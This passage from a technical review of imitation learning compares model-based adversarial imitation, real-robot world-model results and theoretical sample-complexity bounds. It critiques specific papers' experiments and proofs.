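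These results are averages over only three random seeds, and the other methods may not have been well tuned. Behavioural cloning scored 2,857 on Hopper and 2,697 on Walker2d with the same 64 demonstrations, whereas *Rethinking ValueDice* had nearly matched the expert on such robots by cloning a single complete run with weight decay. Li and colleagues also did not compare MB-AIL with HyPER, which uses the same number of demonstrations and models, or with a version of MB-AIL without optimism, so the savings may come from having a model at all. In a test on a small grid, they corrupted some of the transitions used for the learner's updates. Performance held up when few states were affected and fell as the number grew, but the learner used ordinary Q-learning with random exploration, so the result is weak evidence about MB-AIL itself.

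### Forty minutes on a real robot

HyPER, IQ-MPC and MB-AIL were all tested in simulation, where environment steps are quick and the extra computation may cancel out the time saved by taking fewer of them. On a physical robot, using more computation to take fewer steps can determine whether the robot learns the task at all. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far. Its system, MPAIL2, learns from recordings of the task that don't include actions or rewards. It learns an encoder, a dynamics model, a reward, a value function and a policy from scratch, and it plans with the model at every step, much as IQ-MPC does.

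MPAIL2 learned to pick up and place an object in under 40 minutes, including resets and network updates. At 20 decisions a second, 40 minutes would allow at most 48,000 steps, compared with GAIL's 25 million. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs. The best checkpoint is the saved version that did best in later tests.

| Method | Pushing a block | Pick-and-place | Mug on a plate |
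|---|---|---|---|
| MPAIL2, best checkpoint | 100 | 82 | 55 |
| MPAIL2, last checkpoint | 62 | 68 | 35 |
| Without planning, best checkpoint | 64 | 16 | 4 |
| DAC (no model or planning) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behavioural cloning | 94 | 12 | 34 |

Han and colleagues gave DAC as many of MPAIL2's other features as they could, which makes the comparison between the two informative. A model without planning achieved some success, and planning added much more. They argue that the planner steadies the robot when the adversarial reward shifts, because it can revise its actions at once instead of waiting for the policy to catch up. A reinforcement learning method that received both rewards and the expert's actions also scored zero after the same amount of interaction.

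The last checkpoint is the fairer measure for anyone who can't test every saved version. By that measure, MPAIL2 is far better than cloning at pick-and-place, no better with the mug, and clearly worse at pushing the block. Performance often fell after its peak, so knowing when to stop training is still a practical problem.

MPAIL2 also can't follow Ross and Bagnell's advice to mix in expert data when fitting the model, because its expert recordings contain no actions. The model learns the expert's route only once the robot starts to follow it. The method still works in 40 minutes, which suggests that mixing in expert data matters less for short tasks with flexible models than it did for linear models of a helicopter.

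Relying more on simulated runs would save more interaction, but *WorldSample* (2026), which concerns reinforcement learning on real robots, warns that a policy trained mostly on a world model's predictions is unprepared for the real task, because such models can produce false images or respond wrongly to actions. To limit real interaction, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Recipe for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Manipulation*, instead let the learner gather experience in a conventional robot simulator and then fine-tune its world model on a small amount of real expert data. This raised success rates on the real robot by at least 113 per cent over offline imitation methods, but it requires someone to build the simulator first.

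A robot that has learned a model can in principle reuse it for other tasks. Han and colleagues tested this by reversing the direction of the pick-and-place task. MPAIL2 reached 94 per cent at its best checkpoint when it started from the networks it had already trained, and 53 per cent when it started from scratch. By the last checkpoint the two results were almost the same, at 47 and 43 per cent.

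## How many demonstrations and how many interactions are needed in theory

Experiments like these show how many demonstrations and interactions a method needed on particular robots, while theorems apply to whole classes of tasks. An upper bound is a number of demonstrations and episodes that is enough for some algorithm on every task in the class, and a lower bound is a number such that every algorithm needs at least that many on some task. Both usually ignore constant factors, so they are better for describing how the required number grows than for predicting the number itself.

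### The main bounds on one scale

Some papers allow a reward of 1 per step, so a run of H steps can earn up to H, while others cap the total for a run at 1. The table below uses the second scale, where ε = 0.05 means the learner loses at most 5 per cent of the largest possible total. Replacing ε with Hε converts a bound from the first scale to the second.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) covers cloning with a table that has a separate entry for every state and step. The bounds by Foster and colleagues cover cloning with any class of policies. MB-TAIL, from *Provably Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with Unknown Transitions* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023), explores the environment to learn a transition model and then imitates the expert inside that model. OPT-AIL (model-free) and MB-AIL (model-based) are the optimistic algorithms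 described earlier.

| Method | Expert | Demonstrations N | Episodes K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning with a table | deterministic | HS/ε | 0 |
| Cloning, any policy class | deterministic | L(policies)/ε | 0 |
| Cloning, any policy class | random | σ_E² L(policies)/ε² | 0 |
| MB-TAIL (uses tables) | deterministic | √H S/ε | HS²A/ε² |
| OPT-AIL | any | L(rewards)/ε² | H² d (L(rewards) + L(Q))/ε² |
| MB-AIL | any | σ_E² L(rewards)/ε² + L(rewards)/ε | (1 + σ² d L(models) + σ² L(rewards))/ε² + (d L(models) + L(rewards))/ε |

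S and A are the numbers of states and actions. L(policies) is the logarithm of the number of policies the learner chooses between, and L(rewards), L(models) and L(Q) are the same for rewards, transition models and Q-functions. For an infinite class, the number used is how many members are needed to approximate all the rest. σ_E² is the variance of the expert's total reward from run to run, and σ² is the largest such variance for any policy the learner might use. Neither can exceed 0.25 on this scale. d measures how many situations a learner can still predict wrongly after fitting everything it has seen so far. OPT-AIL and MB-AIL define d slightly differently.

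The entries for OPT-AIL and for cloning with any policy class follow the conversions in Li and colleagues' MB-AIL paper. That paper states MB-TAIL's interaction bound once with 1/ε and once with 1/ε². The MB-TAIL paper has 1/ε².

Halving the allowed error ε doubles the number of demonstrations or interactions needed if that number scales as 1/ε, and quadruples it if it scales as 1/ε². Reducing the error from 10 per cent to 1 per cent multiplies the number by 10 and 100 respectively.

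Some of the differences in how the bounds depend on H come from their assumptions. If a policy can choose a separate action for each state and step, there are A^(HS) policies, so L(policies) is HS log A, and the general cloning bound matches the table's first row apart from log A. If the expert follows the same rule at every step, there are only A^S policies and H drops out. MB-AIL's bounds also have no H outside logarithms, partly because Li and colleagues assume that the reward and the dynamics are the same at every step, whereas OPT-AIL allows a different reward at each step.

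Even when nothing is random (σ² = 0), MB-AIL's bound on interactions does not fall to 1/ε, because the bound on K also contains a 1/ε² term that is not multiplied by σ². This term comes from the algorithm that updates the reward, whose average error shrinks only as 1/√K. Li and colleagues omit it from their summary table.

### What the bounds come to

With 1,000 states, 10 actions, runs of 100 steps and ε = 0.01, cloning with a table needs 10 million demonstrations. MB-TAIL needs only 1 million, but it also needs 10 trillion episodes of interaction. These figures ignore constants and logarithms.

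MB-TAIL needs so many interactions because it explores so thoroughly. It acts without any reward until its model can predict the value of every policy under every possible reward to within a set error. It then estimates how often the expert visits each state-action pair and searches for the policy that best reproduces those frequencies in the model. The final loss is at most twice the model's error, plus twice the error in the expert's estimated frequencies, plus the error left by the search. At the river, it would keep wading until it had accurately estimated the ford's success rate, even if no plausible reward made wading worthwhile.

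The alternative of learning the dynamics from the demonstrations looks far worse. Xu and colleagues list a bound for an early method by Syed and Schapire that does this. On the common scale it is

N = S/ε² + H³S³A/ε³

The first term is the number of demonstrations needed to learn where the expert goes, which is 10 million in the example. The second is the number needed to estimate the dynamics from the same recordings, which is 10²². The formula expresses the coverage problem mathematically, but it is an upper bound for one algorithm, so a better method may need far fewer demonstrations.

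The first term alone applies to a learner that already knows the dynamics and matches how often the expert visits each state. Cloning's HS/ε is Hε times as large, so matching needs fewer demonstrations when runs are long and the tolerance is loose. With 1,000 steps, matching needs a hundredth as many demonstrations as cloning at a 10 per cent loss, but ten times as many at a 0.01 per cent loss. This agrees with the small-sample results for adversarial imitation, which had its largest advantage on long tasks with one or a few demonstrations.

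On the hardest tasks, no method that uses demonstrations alone can need fewer than cloning's HS/ε, a result that Xu and colleagues use in their analysis of those small-sample cases. MB-TAIL needs fewer by a factor of √H because it also interacts with the environment. It needs only as many demonstrations as the best known method that is given the true dynamics, so in this setting interaction fully replaces knowledge of the dynamics.

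### When a reward is simpler than a policy

A learner that clones the expert has to pick one policy from all those it can represent. The number of demonstrations it needs grows in proportion to only the logarithm of the number of policies, because each demonstration can rule out a share of the remaining candidates. MB-AIL instead uses demonstrations to choose a reward and interaction to choose a transition model, then computes a policy from the two. The demonstrations only have to distinguish between rewards, so L(rewards) replaces L(policies) in the bound on N.

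Suppose a map has 1,000 forks, each with a choice between a road and a ford, and the reward depends on ten yes-or-no facts about the traveller, such as whether they mind getting wet. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies but only 2¹⁰ rewards, so L(policies) is 693 and L(rewards) is 6.9. With ε = 0.05 and σ_E² = 0.1, the bound is about 13,900 demonstrations for cloning a deterministic expert and about 420 for MB-AIL. At ε = 0.001, both bounds are about 700,000. For smaller ε, cloning needs fewer demonstrations because its bound grows as 1/ε, while MB-AIL's grows as 1/ε².

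This example overstates MB-AIL's advantage, since most of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies make no sense for any traveller on any rivers. A cloning learner could keep only the policies that are optimal for some combination of reward and transition model, so L(policies) would be at most L(rewards) + L(models). SERD does roughly this when it fits a reward and a model together to the expert's choices. Compared with such a learner, interaction removes at most the L(models) term, the information about the dynamics that the expert's choices would otherwise have to supply.

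A small class of rewards is also not enough by itself. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) prove that a learner that assumes only that it can represent the true reward cannot, in general, imitate efficiently when a task has more than one step. This result does not apply to MB-AIL, which also assumes a class of transition models that contains the true one. Because of that class, MB-AIL's bounds depend on L(models) and d.

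Viano and colleagues propose learning the expert's Q-function because it can be simpler than the expert's policy. If two bridges are equally good and the expert chooses between them by some complicated habit, a cloning learner has to represent that habit, while the Q-function only records that both bridges are worth the same. Their algorithm, OVI, queries the expert for the action it would take in the states the learner itself reaches, as DAgger does. It needs at most about H⁵ log(A) L(Q)/ε⁴ queries, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 16. They also prove that, without further assumptions, no learner can get this benefit from recordings alone, because the number of demonstrations has to grow with the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policies.

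In the experiments, the expert was a network 64 units wide, and the learners had either ten demonstrations or ten rounds of questions. OVI did better than cloning, DAgger and an offline value-based method, with the largest gains when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. This supports the idea of learning something simpler than the policy, but OVI needs the expert's time as well as environment steps.

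### The network-size test

Li and colleagues shrank the reward network and the policy network in turn and recorded the learner's final score. They offer the results as evidence that rewards are simpler than policies in practice.

| Reward network | Policy network | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 256 units | 2 layers of 1,024 units | 4,170 |
| 2 layers of 128 units | 2 layers of 1,024 units | 4,110 |
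| 1 layer of 256 units | 2 layers of 1,024 units | 4,125 |
| 2 layers of 256 units | 2 layers of 256 units | 705 |

Shrinking the reward network made almost no difference, but shrinking the policy network lowered the score sharply. The smaller policy network was probably hard to train by reinforcement learning, rather than too small to represent a good policy. The full-size score is identical to MB-AIL's score on Walker2d, so the task is presumably the same. On Walker2d, a cloning network with two layers of 256 units scored 2,697, which shows that a network of that size can represent a policy almost four times as good as the one MB-AIL found.

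The theory also concerns how many demonstrations a learner needs, which the test doesn't measure, since all four runs apparently had the same number. A better test would reduce the number of demonstrations and check whether performance drops less with a simpler reward class.

A smaller experiment by Li and colleagues comes closer. On a 9 × 9 grid with a single demonstration, they forced the learned reward to be constant within square blocks of cells. The interactive learner did about as well as cloning when every cell had its own reward, and came close to the best possible score when the blocks were larger. The blocks let the learner generalise from the cells the expert visited to their neighbours, which is what a simple reward class should do. Like the grid test with corrupted transitions, this experiment used ordinary Q-learning, so it supports the general idea more than MB-AIL in particular.

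### A predictable expert in an unpredictable world

Randomness can come from the expert's choices or from the environment's response, and it affects cloning and MB-AIL differently. The table gives the main term in the number of demonstrations.

| Expert | Dynamics | Cloning | MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | random or deterministic | σ_E² L(policies)/ε² | σ_E² L(rewards)/ε² |
| deterministic | random | L(policies)/ε | σ_E² L(rewards)/ε² |
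| deterministic | deterministic | L(policies)/ε | L(rewards)/ε |

Cloning does better in the middle row. Suppose an expert always wades at a ford where half of all crossings succeed, and only a success earns the reward of 1. A single demonstration shows a cloning learner what to do there, whether or not the crossing succeeded. MB-AIL compares the expert's average reward with its own, and the expert's average depends on how many of the demonstrated crossings happened to succeed. After N demonstrations, the standard error of that average is 0.5/√N, so reducing it to 0.01 takes 2,500 demonstrations.

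Li and colleagues interpret this as a fundamental gap between cloning and adversarial imitation, but MB-TAIL is a counterexample, at least in tabular problems. It is an adversarial, model-based method that handles random dynamics and needs only √H S/ε demonstrations from a deterministic expert. It builds on a method from *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that copies the expert in states the demonstrations cover and uses the transition probabilities to do better in the other states. The gap therefore applies to methods that use demonstrations only to compute averages, and a method can avoid it by also copying the recorded actions.

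In the tabular setting, Rajaraman and colleagues show that on the order of 1/ε demonstrations are enough even when the expert is stochastic, but their bound is on the loss averaged over possible sets of demonstrations. Most of the other bounds hold with high probability for the set the learner actually has.

In the grid experiments, the interactive learner beat cloning at every level of randomness Li and colleagues tried. This is consistent with the table because both learners had one demonstration of 20 steps, and the cloning learner acted at random in any state outside it. Cloning has the advantage in a random world only when there are enough demonstrations to aim for a small error.

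### Is interaction ever necessary?

Li and colleagues describe MB-AIL's use of interaction as optimal up to logarithms when demonstrations are limited. The claim rests on a lower bound. Leaving out constants, their theorem requires any algorithm that reaches error ε at least half the time to have

N ≥ the larger of σ²/ε² and σ² L(rewards)²

K ≥ σ² L(models)² exp(−N)/ε²

The factor exp(−N) arises because demonstrations very quickly replace interaction in the environment used to derive the bound on K. The first action there consists of many yes-or-no choices, and the better answer to each depends on the dynamics. A learner can discover these answers by experiment, or by taking a majority vote over the demonstrations, since the expert gives the better answer three times in four. With 20 demonstrations, the vote is wrong on fewer than 1 per cent of the choices.

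Demonstrations replace interaction so quickly that the theorem's requirements on the number of demonstrations, N, and the number of interaction episodes, K, rarely matter together. With σ = 0.1, ε = 0.001 and L(models) = 100, the bound on K is 100 million episodes if there are no demonstrations. It falls below one episode at 19 demonstrations, but the theorem requires 10,000. When N is σ²/ε², the minimum the theorem allows, the bound on K becomes L(models)² × x exp(−x), where x = σ²/ε². This is at most 0.37 L(models)², when σ equals ε. For L(models) = 100, that maximum is about 3,700 episodes, and the bound is already below one at σ = 4ε.

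In the proof, the requirement of σ²/ε² demonstrations comes from an environment in which the expert's preferences are hard to detect. The 1/ε² in the interaction bound comes from a different environment, in which the dynamics are hard to detect. An algorithm that must handle both needs enough demonstrations for the first, which is far more than it needs to avoid interaction in the second. Considering only the second environment doesn't fix the bound, because the theorem still requires σ² L(rewards)² demonstrations there. That is 25 if L(rewards) is 50, and the proof assumes a reward class of at least about that size.

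The full theorem has another term for K, which shrinks only as exp(−N/L(models)²). This term is proportional to ε² instead of 1/ε², so it gets smaller as the target gets stricter. Yet Li and colleagues seem to rely on its slower decay when they conclude that interaction at the full 1/ε² rate is necessary whenever N is well below L(models)². The proof also drops a factor from this term, and that factor would be roughly exp(−400) in the example with 10,000 demonstrations. With the correct exponent, the 1/ε² rate holds only when there are very few demonstrations.

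The bound on N also contains an error. The proof multiplies 1/ε² by a constant that contains ½ − log 2, which is negative, so the printed bound places no constraint on N. A more careful version of the same argument would probably fix this. Foster and colleagues give a lower bound of the same form, σ_E²/ε², for learners that only have demonstrations from a random expert.

The theorem supports the optimality claim only when there are almost no demonstrations. If d is also 100, MB-AIL's upper bound in the example is about 100 million episodes, the same as the lower bound at N = 0. This case is close to ordinary reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues point out that a learner with only one candidate reward needs no demonstrations, so it only has to learn the dynamics. Their robot experiments used 64 demonstrations, where exp(−64) is about 10⁻²⁸, so the theorem does not show that MB-AIL's interaction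 was near the minimum.

Li and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the bound becomes trivial when demonstrations are numerous, a case they identify with behavioural cloning. This takes only about log(σ L(models)/ε) demonstrations, up to a constant. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, which shares two authors with MB-AIL, state that interaction is not always necessary, since offline cloning can succeed without it. How much interaction a learner needs when it has a moderate number of demonstrations remains open.

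### A faster rate for an easier target

Zhou and colleagues prove that the error of their model-free algorithm shrinks as 1/K + 1/N, even when the expert is random. The numbers of demonstrations and interactions needed to reach error ε are then both proportional to 1/ε, which none of the interactive methods in the main table achieves. The algorithm penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy, with strength τ, and penalises large rewards, with strength α.

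With these penalties, the 1/ε rates measure how close the learner comes to solving the penalised problem, whose solution may still do worse than the expert under the true reward. If the reference policy chooses actions uniformly, the penalties can be as large as τH log A and αH/2. Making both smaller than ε requires reducing τ and α in proportion to ε. Since the bound on K contains 1/(τε) and the bound on N contains 1/(αε), both bounds then return to 1/ε². Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their rates do not carry over directly to the ordinary loss. The result is more relevant to someone who wants the penalties anyway, for instance to keep a robot close to a policy already known to be safe.

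### Bounds for recovering the reward

All the bounds so far concern matching the expert's return. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, study the harder goal of recovering every reward under which the expert is optimal. Each such reward has the form

r(s,a) = V(s) − Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) − (a penalty, if the expert never takes a in s)

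where V can be any value function and the penalty any number that is not negative. The formula contains P, so errors in the transition model distort the reward here too.

Zhao and colleagues give an offline algorithm that needs a number of samples polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps. That number also depends on a coverage coefficient, which compares the recorded visits with those of the policy used to judge the reward and is again about 400 for a policy that always takes the ford. The algorithm applies pessimism directly to the rewards. In the online version, the learner explores and asks the expert what it would do, and polynomially many samples are again enough. They conclude that inverse reinforcement learning is "not much harder than standard RL" in a certain sense. This conclusion holds for a learner who can explore or has recordings with good coverage, but a handful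 of demonstrations from a careful expert does not provide that coverage.

### When the dynamics are already known

In some applications the dynamics are already known. On a road map, turning left at a junction leads to a known street, so a route planner can work out where any sequence of turns ends. L(models) is then zero, and the learner can plan without interacting with the environment.

Maximum causal entropy learning becomes a form of cloning in this case. Each candidate reward implies one policy, so choosing the reward that makes the recorded turns most likely also chooses a policy. The bound by Foster and colleagues then applies with L(rewards) in place of L(policies), provided one of these policies matches the expert's. The learner benefits from a simple reward without any interaction. Zhou and colleagues cite a related 2026 result by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, in which a statistical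 measure of the distance from the expert's behaviour shrinks as 1/N for rewards that are weighted sums of features. The main remaining difficulty is the computation in the inner loop. If the reward depends on traffic, a planner that knows the streets also needs data to estimate how long each one will take.

In text generation, the dynamics are known exactly. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the next state is the old text with that token added. A language model can therefore generate practice runs without risk. Viano and colleagues treat training a small language model to imitate a larger one as imitation learning of this kind. The scarce resources are the larger model's answers and computing time.

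The search is hard even when the dynamics are known. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. Viano and colleagues point out that earlier theoretical methods for learning a reward in this setting have to sample and reweight complete responses, which is intractable. OVI uses a value function to break the problem into one decision per token, and they prove that this reduces computation exponentially.

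The dynamics are no longer known once the text includes replies that the language model didn't write, such as a user's answer or search results. Predicting these replies requires a model of users or of the search tool, and demonstrations cover only the questions the expert chose to ask. L(models) is then no longer zero, and finding out what a different question would have led to requires asking it or finding someone who has.
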